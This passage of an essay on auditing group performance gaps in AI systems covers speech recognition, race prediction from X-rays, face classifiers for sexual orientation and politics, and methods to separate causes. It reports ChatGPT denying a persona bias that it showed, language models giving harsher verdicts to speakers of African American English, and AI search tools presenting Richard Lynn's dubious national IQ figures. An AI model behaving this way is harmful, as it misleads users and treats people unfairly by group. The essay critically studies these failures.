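Differences among the Black speakers support the dialect explanation. Error rates rose with the number of dialect features in a person's speech, and were lower in Rochester than in Princeville, where speakers used more of them. This result is more informative than the skin tone experiment's finding of no effect, because it shows that the suspected cause does affect errors among people of the same race. But it does not show how much of the gap between Black and white speakers dialect explains, for the same reason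 that a cause of IQ differences within a group need not explain a gap between groups.

These results are not evidence that Black speakers are less intelligible. People had to understand the interviews to write the reference transcripts that the researchers used to score the systems.

Some speech recognizers released since 2020, such as OpenAI's Whisper, use a single network to turn sound into text, so researchers can't neatly assign a gap to an acoustic or a language model. They can still compare how well the system transcribes identical phrases spoken by different groups to find out whether the gap depends on the words.

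Newer designs can also produce new kinds of group gap. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. These errors were more common for speakers with aphasia and in recordings with longer stretches without speech. People with aphasia often pause for longer, so a feature of their speech contributes to the gap, but the error occurs because the system sometimes fills silence with words.

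## If a model can tell groups apart, has it found an innate difference?

Face and speech recognition models make more errors for some groups than for others, but other models have drawn attention for their accuracy, such as those that identify a patient's race from an X-ray. This accuracy shows only that the model's inputs differ between the groups on average, though people may take it as proof that the groups differ by nature. A camera could sort Lewontin's stunted corn from the tall batch almost perfectly, although the two batches had no average genetic difference.

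### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays taken at hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta.

The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the chance that the network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1. The AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a different hospital system. Networks trained on other kinds of image had AUCs from 0.81 for mammograms to 0.96 for chest CT scans.

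To find out what the networks were using, Gichoya and colleagues tested whether simpler information could identify race equally well.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Full chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

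They also degraded the images. Networks still identified race in pictures filtered so heavily that radiologists could not recognize them as X-rays. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with the whole. The results also held for images from a single type of scanner or a single hospital. The AUC did fall sharply, to 0.75, when the training data had the same mix of diseases in each group. But balancing the diseases may also have left fewer images to learn from, so the drop is hard to interpret.

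These results make a reasonable case for a physical difference between the groups. Quirks of one hospital cannot explain a signal that carries over to others. Gichoya and colleagues also cite studies in which Black patients had denser bones than white patients on average. They considered whether a lifetime of different living conditions might leave the signal, but networks identified race about equally well at every age.

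But a physical difference need not be innate, since diet, work, illness and earlier treatment also change the body. A high AUC also doesn't mean that the groups differ greatly in any one respect. Suppose a network can extract 100 independent measurements from an image, and the groups' averages differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation on each. One measurement gives an AUC of 0.57, about as good as the diagnoses in the table. Ten together give 0.71, and all 100 give 0.96. The network can then identify race with high accuracy, although about 40 percent of the lower-scoring group score above the other group's average on each measurement.

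The same arithmetic explains how Gichoya and colleagues could rule out one explanation after another without finding the cause. It applies whether the 100 small differences come from genes, living conditions or how staff take X-rays.

### How the X-ray was taken

Later work found that part of the signal comes from how staff take X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter, which found that technical settings such as the view were major contributors. The view is the direction of the beam, which usually enters from the back when a patient stands and from the front when a patient lies in bed. If a hospital X-rays one racial group in bed more often than others, the view is a clue to race that has nothing to do with anatomy.

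In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels in each of 298,827 X-rays had each shade of gray, then discarded the images. From those counts alone, a model could distinguish Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77. The data were pooled from several hospitals with different shares of Black patients, so the model may have scored higher by recognizing the hospital. Within single collections of images, the AUC was 0.73 at best. The counts also carry some information about body build, because a larger body changes how much of the image is dark.

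Yet equipment settings cannot be the whole answer. Burns and colleagues also trained a network on full images from one make and model of scanner, with the voltage fixed and the exposure kept within a narrow range. Its AUC was still 0.99. They did not hold the view fixed, however.

Two other studies concluded that the signal comes mostly from confounders, meaning other factors that vary with race, but their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) tested a network that distinguished white from non-white patients. Its AUC was about 0.93 on a test set in which sex and age were not skewed by race. It fell to 0.87 when all the white patients were women and all the others were men, and to 0.85 with a similar skew by age. The paper suggests that such confounders may be the main basis for predicting race. But if the network had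 relied mainly on sex or age, these skews should have lowered the AUC much more.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The system compared images that a network had classified, with over 95 percent confidence, as coming from white or Asian patients. It reported more implanted ports for delivering drugs and more breathing tubes at a particular height in the white patients' images, which suggests differences in treatment. It also reported more normal findings in the Asian patients' images.

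Shen and colleagues concluded that non-biological confounders largely drive the identification of race. However, the system also listed hernias and over-inflated lungs, which are features of the body, among the white patients. The network also may not use a given difference between two sets of images to tell them apart. On a benchmark with known answers, the system's first description was right only 47 percent of the time.

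### Does a diagnostic model use race?

Gichoya and colleagues warned that AI models "appear to make use of" their ability to learn race "to produce different health outcomes" across racial groups, but their experiments did not test this. Earlier studies had found that AI models missed disease more often in Black patients, and the new evidence that models can learn race suggested a mechanism. Sutariya and Petersen point out that a model's ability to learn race does not mean that a model trained for something else uses it.

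One study trained a network to diagnose disease, froze the part that processes images, and tried to predict race from that part's output. The AUC was 0.64, far below the 0.94 or more of networks trained to identify race. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78 for three general-purpose image models. Within each model, how strongly it encoded a patient's demographics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to an information leak.

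Sutariya and Petersen also tried to remove the racial signal and tested the results on images from another hospital system. Cropping each image to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered it further, to 0.57, but made diagnosis worse. The average gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups shrank slightly after cropping, from 0.078 to 0.068, but did not shrink after blacking out, so the version that encoded race least was not the fairest. Finding that a diagnostic model encodes race gives an auditor a reason to check for a gap, but does not establish that one exists or explain it.

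### Sexual orientation from photographs

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then at Stanford, made a much more direct claim about innate causes. In a study that circulated in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2018, they took 35,326 photographs from public profiles on a US dating website. They ran the photographs through a network built to recognize individual faces, then trained a classifier on its output to distinguish gay from straight people. Given one photograph each of a gay and a straight man, the classifier correctly identified the gay man 81 percent of the time. The figure for women was 71 percent. Human judges were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

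Wang and Kosinski wrote that their results gave "strong support" to the prenatal hormone theory, as The Conversation quotes them. The theory holds that unusual exposure to male hormones in the womb causes same-sex attraction and also makes gay men's faces more feminine and lesbians' faces more masculine. The researchers' best evidence was a second classifier that used only the positions of facial features. It could distinguish gay from straight men 75 percent of the time and gay from straight women 63 percent of the time from the outline of the face alone, which people cannot easily change by grooming.

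An accuracy of 81 percent between pairs does not mean that the classifier is right about 81 percent of men. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object that such studies strip the context from a social phenomenon, and point out that such a classifier would work badly in the general population, where gay people are a minority. Suppose 60 of 1,000 men are gay and the scores follow bell curves of equal spread. A threshold that flags 30 of the gay men would also flag about 101 straight men, so more than three-quarters of the men flagged would be straight.

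### Glasses, make-up and camera angles

The main reply was *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by the Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and the Princeton psychologist Todorov. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did. Gay men and women were more likely than straight people to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Straight men were 29 percent more likely to work outdoors, which could explain why their faces looked darker in Wang and Kosinski's average images.

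Answers to seven of these questions identified the lesbian in a pair of women 70 percent of the time, almost as often as the classifier did from photographs. Eyeshadow alone gave 63 percent. Height, which is largely beyond a person's control, gave 51 percent, even though very tall women were more common among lesbians. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported no such figure for men, so their survey does not show that habits can account for the classifier's 81 percent accuracy for men.

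Wang and Kosinski had suggested that low exposure to male hormones in the womb might give gay men thinner beards. In the survey, however, men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men their age. The difference appeared among younger men, as one would expect if fashion caused it.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed that the face shapes differed because straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. They inferred the camera angle from Wang and Kosinski's average faces, in which the straight men's nostrils were more prominent, and did not measure it.

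A master's student in South Africa tested these ideas on new data. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, collected 20,910 photographs from dating websites, without limiting them to white Americans as Wang and Kosinski had. The results confirmed that a classifier could predict orientation from the photographs:

| Information the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the face | 68% | 77% |
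| Positions of facial features only | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred photograph | 63% | 72% |

Leuner found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation, which counts against the camera-angle explanation. The classifiers still worked after Leuner controlled for facial hair and glasses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed themselves with different glasses, make-up and angles, and these changes did not alter the classifiers' predictions, although that test covered only a few people.

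The results with blurred photographs weaken the case for an innate difference. Blurring removes most of the face's shape and leaves the main colors of the face and its immediate background, yet the classifier did as well as the one that used shape alone. Lighting, make-up, a tan or the choice of setting could produce such a signal. The two studies' results also differed on which sex is easier to classify, which counts somewhat against the idea that both detected the same inborn trait, though their samples differed too.

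Leuner left the cause open, and neither study can settle it. Wang and Kosinski did not measure hormones, and everyone in their photographs had chosen how to present themselves to potential partners. Photographs taken under standard conditions would be a better test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which human judges shown such photographs did no better than chance, but a classifier might detect something that people miss.

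### Politics, personality and crime

Kosinski has since applied this better test to political views. In a 2021 paper in *Scientific Reports*, an algorithm used profile photographs of more than a million people to pick which member of a liberal-conservative pair was conservative. It was right 72 percent of the time, and 69 percent when the pair matched in age, sex and ethnicity. These were ordinary profile photographs, so the objections about grooming and setting apply again.

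A 2024 study by Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang answered many of those objections by photographing 591 people in a laboratory, with expression, head position and self-presentation controlled. After the researchers removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions still correlated with people's political views at 0.22. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21.

This is the best evidence that faces carry some information beyond presentation, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in political views. The cause is unknown. Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, which could reflect body weight as easily as genes. Studies of personality have found correlations of similar size. A 2020 study by Alexander Kachur and colleagues, which used volunteers' selfies, reported an average of about 0.24 across five traits.

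Claims about crime are even weaker. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a study by two computer scientists in China who reported identifying "criminals" from government ID photographs with nearly 90 percent accuracy. The study's labels may be biased, because police and courts decide who counts as a criminal. If they pursue people of a certain appearance more often, the accuracy partly measures how well the classifier reproduces their choices.

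### Language models in a persona

A model that classifies X-rays or photographs at least receives information about the people in them. The language models behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text, can produce differences between groups without any information about a person.

*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 on reasoning questions after giving it a persona, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. The model scored lower with most personas than as a "human", and with some it scored lower than as an "average human". It scored 28 percent lower as a religious person than as a Jewish person, although many Jewish people are religious. When the researchers asked it directly, the model denied having any such bias.

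The model and the questions stayed the same, and only the label changed. No study of people can match that control. The model could answer more questions correctly than it did under most personas, so the drop cannot reflect a lack of ability in the model. It cannot reflect the groups' abilities either, because none of their members took the test.

Even if the model learned the differences from accurate reports, such as published test results, and imitates them faithfully, it adds nothing to those reports, which psychologists can examine directly. A published gap in scores does not show how much of the gap is due to *G* and how much to *E*, and a model that repeats the gap cannot show this either. The model also learned from jokes, insults and fiction, and its answers do not separate these from measurements.

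Experiments with dialect use a similar control. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgments about the speaker, without mentioning race. In an invented trial where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. In a murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent of speakers of standard English.

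Some of the paired statements had the same meaning, so differences in content cannot explain the pattern in those pairs. None of the statements contained evidence of guilt either. The remaining explanation is that the models learned from text to associate the dialect with certain judgments. As with the personas, the models' open statements gave little sign of the problem, since they described Black people favorably when asked.

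### IQ figures in AI search results

AI search tools can also repeat claims about race and intelligence outright. The Center for Genetics and Society recounts that in 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating a company that promotes race science when he typed the names of countries and "IQ" into Google. Google's AI Overviews, which writes a summary above the search results, gave a figure for each country. According to Mind Matters, it gave 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone.

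WIRED's *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results* (2024) traced the tool's numbers to a dataset by Richard Lynn, who for two decades was president of the Pioneer Fund, a foundation that supported research on race and intelligence. People of Color in Tech (2024) notes that Lynn's work relied on dubious samples and questionable methods.

The figures themselves give reason for doubt. An IQ of 45.07 is 3.7 standard deviations below 100. On a bell curve, only about 1 person in 8,000 in the population used to set the scale would score that low, yet the dataset gives it as the average for a whole country. A poor sample, or a test that does not measure the same ability in both places, is a much more likely explanation. A single number cannot describe Kenya either. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea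 of ‘Race Science’* reports that scores there rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998. Two decimal places make the figure look precise, but a reader cannot learn from it when people took the test or how many did.

Google responded that it wants its summaries to link to high-quality content, but that for some queries little may exist on the web. This explains how the error arises, because if careful researchers decline to publish a national average when the data are too poor, the search tool finds mainly averages published by less careful people.

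WIRED also found that Microsoft's Copilot and the search engine Perplexity cited Lynn's work. Checking Google's figure against the other two would have seemed to confirm it independently, but all three relied on the same author. These tests date from 2024, and the products may answer differently now.

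## What should an auditor assume, and which tests separate the causes?

An auditor who finds a group gap has to assume something about what the measurements show, and often does so without stating it. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) name the two most common assumptions. They distinguish an unobservable quality that matters for a decision, such as intelligence, from the measurement that stands in for it, such as an IQ score.

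- **What you see is what you get.** The measurement closely reflects the quality, so a gap in scores is a gap in the quality.
- **We're all equal.** The groups have almost the same distribution of the quality, so a gap in scores comes from the measuring.

"We're all equal" also has a weaker reading: the groups may differ, but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things people could not control, such as bad local schools. This is a claim about fairness, and no measurement could refute it.

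The two assumptions contradict each other when groups have different average scores, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that disputes over the right measure of fairness are largely disputes over which assumption holds.

### Defaults in the IQ debate

Rushton and Jensen (2005), in *Thirty years of research on race differences in cognitive ability*, drew a similar contrast. Under their discrimination model, groups would have equal outcomes if nobody discriminated. Under their distributional model, outcomes reflect underlying characteristics of the groups. They argued that the evidence pointed to a partly genetic gap, and that policy should therefore give some weight to the distributional model.

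The hereditarian default assumes more than "what you see is what you get". Someone can trust an IQ test completely and still think lead or poor schooling caused the whole gap. Friedler and colleagues show why with the example of a college that could select for ability at admission or for potential at birth. The college could consistently assume that its tests measure current ability accurately and that all groups had equal potential at birth, because these assumptions concern different qualities.

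The best argument for the hereditarian default is its simplicity. Jensen's "default hypothesis" was that genes and environment contribute to differences between groups in the same ratio as to differences within them, so nobody needs to propose a special cause for the gap. It also makes testable predictions. The blog post *Jensen's default hypothesis rejected* (Dienekes, 2006) summarizes one such test, which found that Black and white people answered questions equally well when both had the information the questions required. A summary of one paper is weak evidence, but it addresses the right question.

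The best argument for assuming an environmental cause by default is that Black and white Americans are known to live in different conditions, and that changing conditions have moved average IQ scores by more than 15 points within a generation. Nobody has isolated a genetic difference favoring either group.

Rowe (2005) proposed a compromise in which researchers give the genetic and environmental hypotheses about the same probability before looking at the evidence. This isn't neutral, because it leaves out the possibility that the lower-scoring group has a genetic advantage. A starting probability also doesn't change which hypotheses the evidence can distinguish. Suppose one researcher is 90 percent sure that the gap is partly genetic and another is 10 percent sure. A result that is equally likely under both hypotheses, such as the slope of test scores on ancestry, should leave them at 90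 and 10 percent. If either then reports that figure as a conclusion from the data, they are presenting their starting assumption as a finding.

### When an assumption passes for a finding

Suppose a hospital has 40 places in a treatment program and 100 patients in each of two groups. Its records show 30 sick patients in group A and 10 in group B.

If the records are right, an administrator who assumes the groups are equally sick and gives each 20 places will leave 10 sick patients in group A untreated and treat 10 healthy people in group B. If doctors have missed two-thirds of the cases in group B, that group has 30 sick patients, and an administrator who follows the records will leave 20 of them untreated. The records are the same in both situations, so the administrator cannot tell from them which assumption is true.

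*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a similar example with arrest records, which overstate how often a group reoffends if police are more likely to arrest its members for the same crime.

Both assumptions can be false at once. Friedler and colleagues consider a case where groups really differ but the measurements exaggerate the difference. If the real gap is 5 points and the measured gap is 15, taking the scores at face value overstates the gap by 10 points, and equalizing them erases a real 5-point gap.

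An auditor therefore needs a working assumption, but should state that it is one. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much the assumption matters by simulating cities in which an algorithm makes decisions about residents. In some of the fair cities, bad outcomes clustered in certain districts for legitimate reasons, such as the local job market, and by chance those districts sometimes had more minority residents. An audit that assumed fair outcomes depend only on individual merit wrongly flagged 15.9 percent of these cities. An audit that used the true fair pattern flagged 5.3 percent, close to the intended 5 percent.

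Allowing for more local variation reduces false alarms but also hides real unfairness. The audit detected 46.6 percent of unfair cities with a moderate allowance and 14.6 percent with a generous one. More data cannot settle how much variation to allow, because the data do not show which variation is legitimate. Insurers can reasonably charge more for flood cover in a wet region than in a desert, but lowering a credit score because someone lives in a poor neighborhood is much harder to defend. Jafta and colleagues advise regulators to set the allowance before anyone sees the outcomes, and auditors to report how the verdict would change under a stricter or looser one.

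They also warn against using a threshold from another population. In one simulated city, a fair algorithm scored 0.0468 on their measure of disparity, above a general threshold of 0.0441 but well within the range that a fair system would produce there. In another, an unfair algorithm scored 0.0405, below the general threshold, though a fair system in that city would rarely have scored above 0.0396.

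### Five tests

An auditor can then look for evidence about the cause. These tests run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Check the labels and the sample size, to find out whether the gap is real.
2. Give the system paired inputs that differ only in a cue to group membership, to find out whether it responds to the cue.
3. Reweight the comparison, to find out whether the groups differ in something else that matters.
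4. Run systems built in different ways on the same inputs, to find out whether the gap belongs to one system.
5. Collect the data again under better conditions, or retrain the system, to find out whether changing a suspected cause changes the gap.

The tests are ordered by how much a positive result proves about the cause. A stronger test can still miss the cause, since an experiment can change the wrong thing.

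### Labels and sample size

Labels need checking even in widely used datasets. Software labeled the chest X-rays in two large datasets, NIH and CheXpert, by reading doctors' reports. It could mistake "no change from previous" for a healthy result when the previous X-ray had shown disease. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) kept one image per patient. Their classifiers did considerably better when the researchers preferred images labeled as diseased than when they picked images at random, which they took as evidence of label errors.

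Finding errors in the labels does not prove that they caused the gap. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers mislabeled 25 percent of one group's positive cases. The errors did significant harm only when the model could easily tell the groups apart, as Ceccon and colleagues also found.

The auditor also needs to know what size of gap the test could have detected. If each group has *n* people and an error rate near *p*, a standard approximation gives the smallest gap that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting:

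smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With an error rate of 10 percent, the smallest gap an audit can reliably detect is about 12 percentage points for groups of 100 and 1.2 points for groups of 10,000. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a method for calculating this limit for each subgroup, and calls the range below it a "no-power zone".

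Chance also inflates the gap between the best and worst of several groups. If four groups have the same true error rate and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest and lowest estimates will still differ by about 2 points on average.

### Paired inputs

In a paired-input test, the auditor changes one cue and keeps everything else the same. Friedler and colleagues describe a study of online advertising that defined ads as discriminatory if changing a person's protected status changed which ads the person saw. The dialect experiment with language models worked similarly. If the output changes, the system responds to the cue, and no difference between real members of the groups can explain the change.

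A system that passes can still be unfair because, as Friedler and colleagues note, the test assumes that the rest of the input is the right information to use. The invented hospital's cost model would pass, since it never receives a patient's group. The test is also hard to run on photographs. An auditor can darken the skin in a picture, but the result still differs from a photograph of another person in face shape, hair and lighting.

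### Reweighting and the X-ray gap

Systems for detecting collapsed lungs did worse on women even when trained only on women. Breast tissue seemed a likely cause, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast shadows also make X-rays harder for radiologists to read. Reweighting, which Pfohl and colleagues used to control for a variable, helped explain the gap.

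Weng and colleagues tested whether anatomy explains the gap between men and women in chest X-ray models. They trained models on data with no women, half women and only women. On the NIH images, men had better results whatever the mix, but on CheXpert the gap reversed. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, did not close the gap. Models trained on either dataset showed a large gap only when tested on NIH images. If anatomy were the main cause, the same sex should have had better results in both datasets. Weng and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from unknown features of the datasets.

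A year later *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) identified one. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the chest, and the tube is visible on the X-ray. Models used the tube as a shortcut, giving higher scores to images that showed one whether or not the lung was collapsed.

| Patients whose X-rays show a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
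| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In the NIH images, the shortcut helps the model find more of the men's cases. In CheXpert, it should cause more false alarms among men, which may be why the gap reversed. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the share of drains between men and women in CheXpert, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, some from non-experts, so a smaller gap may remain.

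*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) sets out two conditions for causal comparisons in general, and reweighting works only if both hold. The researcher must have measured every variable that affects both sides of the comparison, and the groups must overlap. Nobody had routinely recorded drains, so an auditor who reweighted by the variables in the database would have left the gap in place. Overlap can fail too. In one set of X-rays from two hospitals, all 552 Hispanic patients came from the same hospital, so no weighting of these X-rays can separate the effect of ethnicity from the effect of the hospital.

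### Systems built in different ways

If even one system lacks the gap, the inputs are not too hard for every system. Some face-recognition algorithms, for example, had no detectable gap in false matches. Finding the same gap in many systems is weaker evidence that the inputs are too hard, because those systems may share another cause.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared 117 chest X-ray models built on nine encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Within each of two hospitals, no model differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without it. But at a shared threshold, the groups' false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 healthy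 X-rays, respectively. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in 299 more models, including some with untrained encoders whose settings were random.

Although 107 of 117 models had the gap, the models separated sick from healthy patients about equally well in every group, which counts against the idea that one group's X-rays are inherently harder to read. The gap came from applying one threshold to groups whose scores ran higher or lower overall. The models also differed less than their number suggests, because they all used the same kind of classifier on top of the encoder and learned from the same kind of labels.

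### New images and new training

The strongest tests change a suspected cause and measure the gap again. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) retrained models on skin photographs, controlling the proportions of men and women and of different ages. They concluded that gaps between the sexes came mainly from imbalanced training data. But models did best on younger patients whatever the mix of ages.

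The result makes the age mix of the training data an unlikely cause of the age gap, but leaves many others. Older patients may have more kinds of lesion, more sun damage or less reliable labels. Raumanns and colleagues are less careful with a study by Klingenberg and others, in which a model trained on equal numbers of men and women detected Alzheimer's disease better in women's brain scans. They take this as a sign that physiology can cause a gap, but equal numbers rule out only unequal representation as the cause. In chest X-rays, training only on women had also failed to close a gap that chest drains later explained.

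Trying different systems, taking new images and retraining all resemble a common garden experiment, which participants in the IQ debate could never run. An auditor can photograph two groups under the same lamps, or retrain a model on data collected the same way for both, then repeat the experiment, changing one condition at a time.

The resemblance is limited because new lamps can equalize the light but not the effects of people's lives on their skin, bones and health. If a gap remained after an auditor equalized everything about the cameras and the training, its cause might lie in the people, but it could still be environmental.

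### An invented audit

An airport gate compares each traveler's face with their passport photograph. An auditor finds that the gate wrongly rejects 2.4 percent of travelers in group A and 4.4 percent in group B. The auditor checks the labels and finds no errors, and darkening or lightening the skin in copies of the photographs barely changes the results.

The auditor suspects the lamps and the age of the passport photographs. The photograph is more than five years old for 20 percent of travelers in group A and 70 percent in group B. The table shows how often the gate wrongly rejects travelers of each kind.

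| | Old lamps, recent photo | Old lamps, old photo | New lamps, recent photo | New lamps, old photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Group B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

The airport installs the new lamps. Group A's error rate falls to 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0, or 1.2 percent, and group B's falls to 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 2.7, or 2.4 percent, so the gap is now 1.2 points. The auditor then reweights group A so that 70 percent of its travelers have old photographs, which raises its rate to 1.7 percent and leaves a gap of 0.7 points.

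In this order, the lamps seem to account for 0.8 points of the gap and the photographs for 0.5. If the auditor had reweighted before the airport changed the lamps, group A's rate would have been 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 4.0, or 3.4 percent, and the gap would have fallen from 2.0 points to 1.0. The photographs would account for 1.0 point and the lamps for 0.3. The split depends on the order because the two causes reinforce each other, as with the diagnostic model's errors. Both orders leave 0.7 points of the gap, and the report should give both splits.

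The new lamps helped both groups, but they also slightly raised the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's, from 1.8 to 2.0.

If the auditor tested 50,000 people in each group, its margin of error is about a quarter of a point, so chance does not explain the remaining gap of 0.7 points. But that gap is the combined effect of everything the auditor did not test. The developer may have trained the system on fewer faces from group B. The camera may sit at the wrong height for some travelers. "More than five years old" may mean six years on average in group A and nine in group B, in which case the variable the auditor controlled for would still contribute.

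The untested causes could also work in opposite directions. Poor training data might add 1.5 points to the gap while some other difference that favors group B removes 0.8. The residual gap can therefore be smaller than the effect of a single cause. Calling it intrinsic would repeat the error of the researchers in Lewontin's story, who mistook a shortage of zinc for a genetic difference.

### Groups that nobody recorded

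The auditor compared groups A and B because the airport had that information, but the people a system handles worst may share some other trait.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic search for such groups. The method clusters images using the model's predictions and a separate network's description of each image, without any demographic information. Among photographs of skin lesions, it found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that the model classified correctly only 5 percent of the time, so the model must have wrongly flagged nearly every benign lesion there. The clusters matched visual features such as a lesion's color and size much better than they matched the patient's sex.

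In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the same method produced the groups of heart X-rays on which the model's accuracy varied so widely. Accuracy ranged only from 80 to 94 percent across groups defined by recorded information such as race, sex, age and image type. The clusters were more strongly associated with how staff took the X-ray than with who the patient was. One of the worst clusters contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent, though only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers.

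Some of this contrast comes from the method, which uses the model's predictions to form clusters and so can group together images that the model scored too high. The worst cluster was of this kind, with a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 2 percent. Not every cluster has an explanation. Two clusters with similar recorded features differed by 24 points in sensitivity.

Even so, the results change how an auditor should interpret a gap between recorded groups. In the chest X-rays, sex was partly a proxy for whether a patient had a drain. For a model using that shortcut, a man without a drain was more like a woman without one than like a man with one.

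A gap can also reverse within a subgroup. In a US health survey that Blau and Fariha analyzed, 37 percent of men and 45 percent of other people often felt nervous. Among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had told them to exercise, 47 percent of men and 43 percent of others did. An auditor who searches enough subgroups will find some reversals by chance, and so should confirm any reversal on new data.

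### What would justify an intrinsic explanation?

A residual gap is not evidence for an intrinsic cause, but other findings could be. An auditor who claims that some people's inputs are harder for any system should be able to show that:

- the gap points the same way across datasets, cameras and systems trained on different data
- a specific feature, measured in each person, predicts errors within each group as well as between them
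- the gap closes when the auditor compares people who match on that feature
- people with relevant expertise also struggle with the same inputs

The breast tissue explanation failed the first of these tests when the gap reversed between datasets. Another suggestion is that women's faces are harder to tell apart because they vary less in height. That variation can be measured, but nobody has yet shown that it accounts for the gap.

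If an explanation passes, the auditor can state it without mentioning the group. For example, if photographs at a certain resolution carry too little information about small faces, the problem also affects men with small faces, and a sharper camera might solve it. The auditor would also need separate evidence to call the feature inborn.

To support a genetic explanation of a gap in human test scores, researchers would have to identify the variants involved, separate their effects from those of family circumstances, and show that the effects hold across populations and conditions and together favor the higher-scoring group. Current polygenic scores do not meet this standard.

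The auditor should be equally careful about blaming the developer or the system. Jafta and colleagues want reports to state that a flagged disparity depends on the declared assumption and is "not proof of a causal mechanism of discrimination".

### Wording for an audit report

For the airport gate, the auditor could write:

> The gate wrongly rejected 2.4 percent of travelers in group A and 4.4 percent in group B, a gap of 2.0 percentage points. We first installed new lamps, which lowered the rates to 1.2 and 2.4 percent and the gap to 1.2 points. Giving both groups the same share of old passport photographs then reduced the gap to 0.7 points (95 percent confidence interval: 0.5 to 0.9). If we had adjusted for the photographs first, they would have accounted for 1.0 point and the lamps for 0.3. Before the audit, we decided to treat lighting and the age of photographs as possible causes of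 the gap, not as justifications for it. We do not know what causes the remaining 0.7 points. We did not test the system's training data, the height of the camera or any other supplier's system. Our results do not show that the faces of people in group B are inherently harder to recognize, or that the supplier treated them unfairly.

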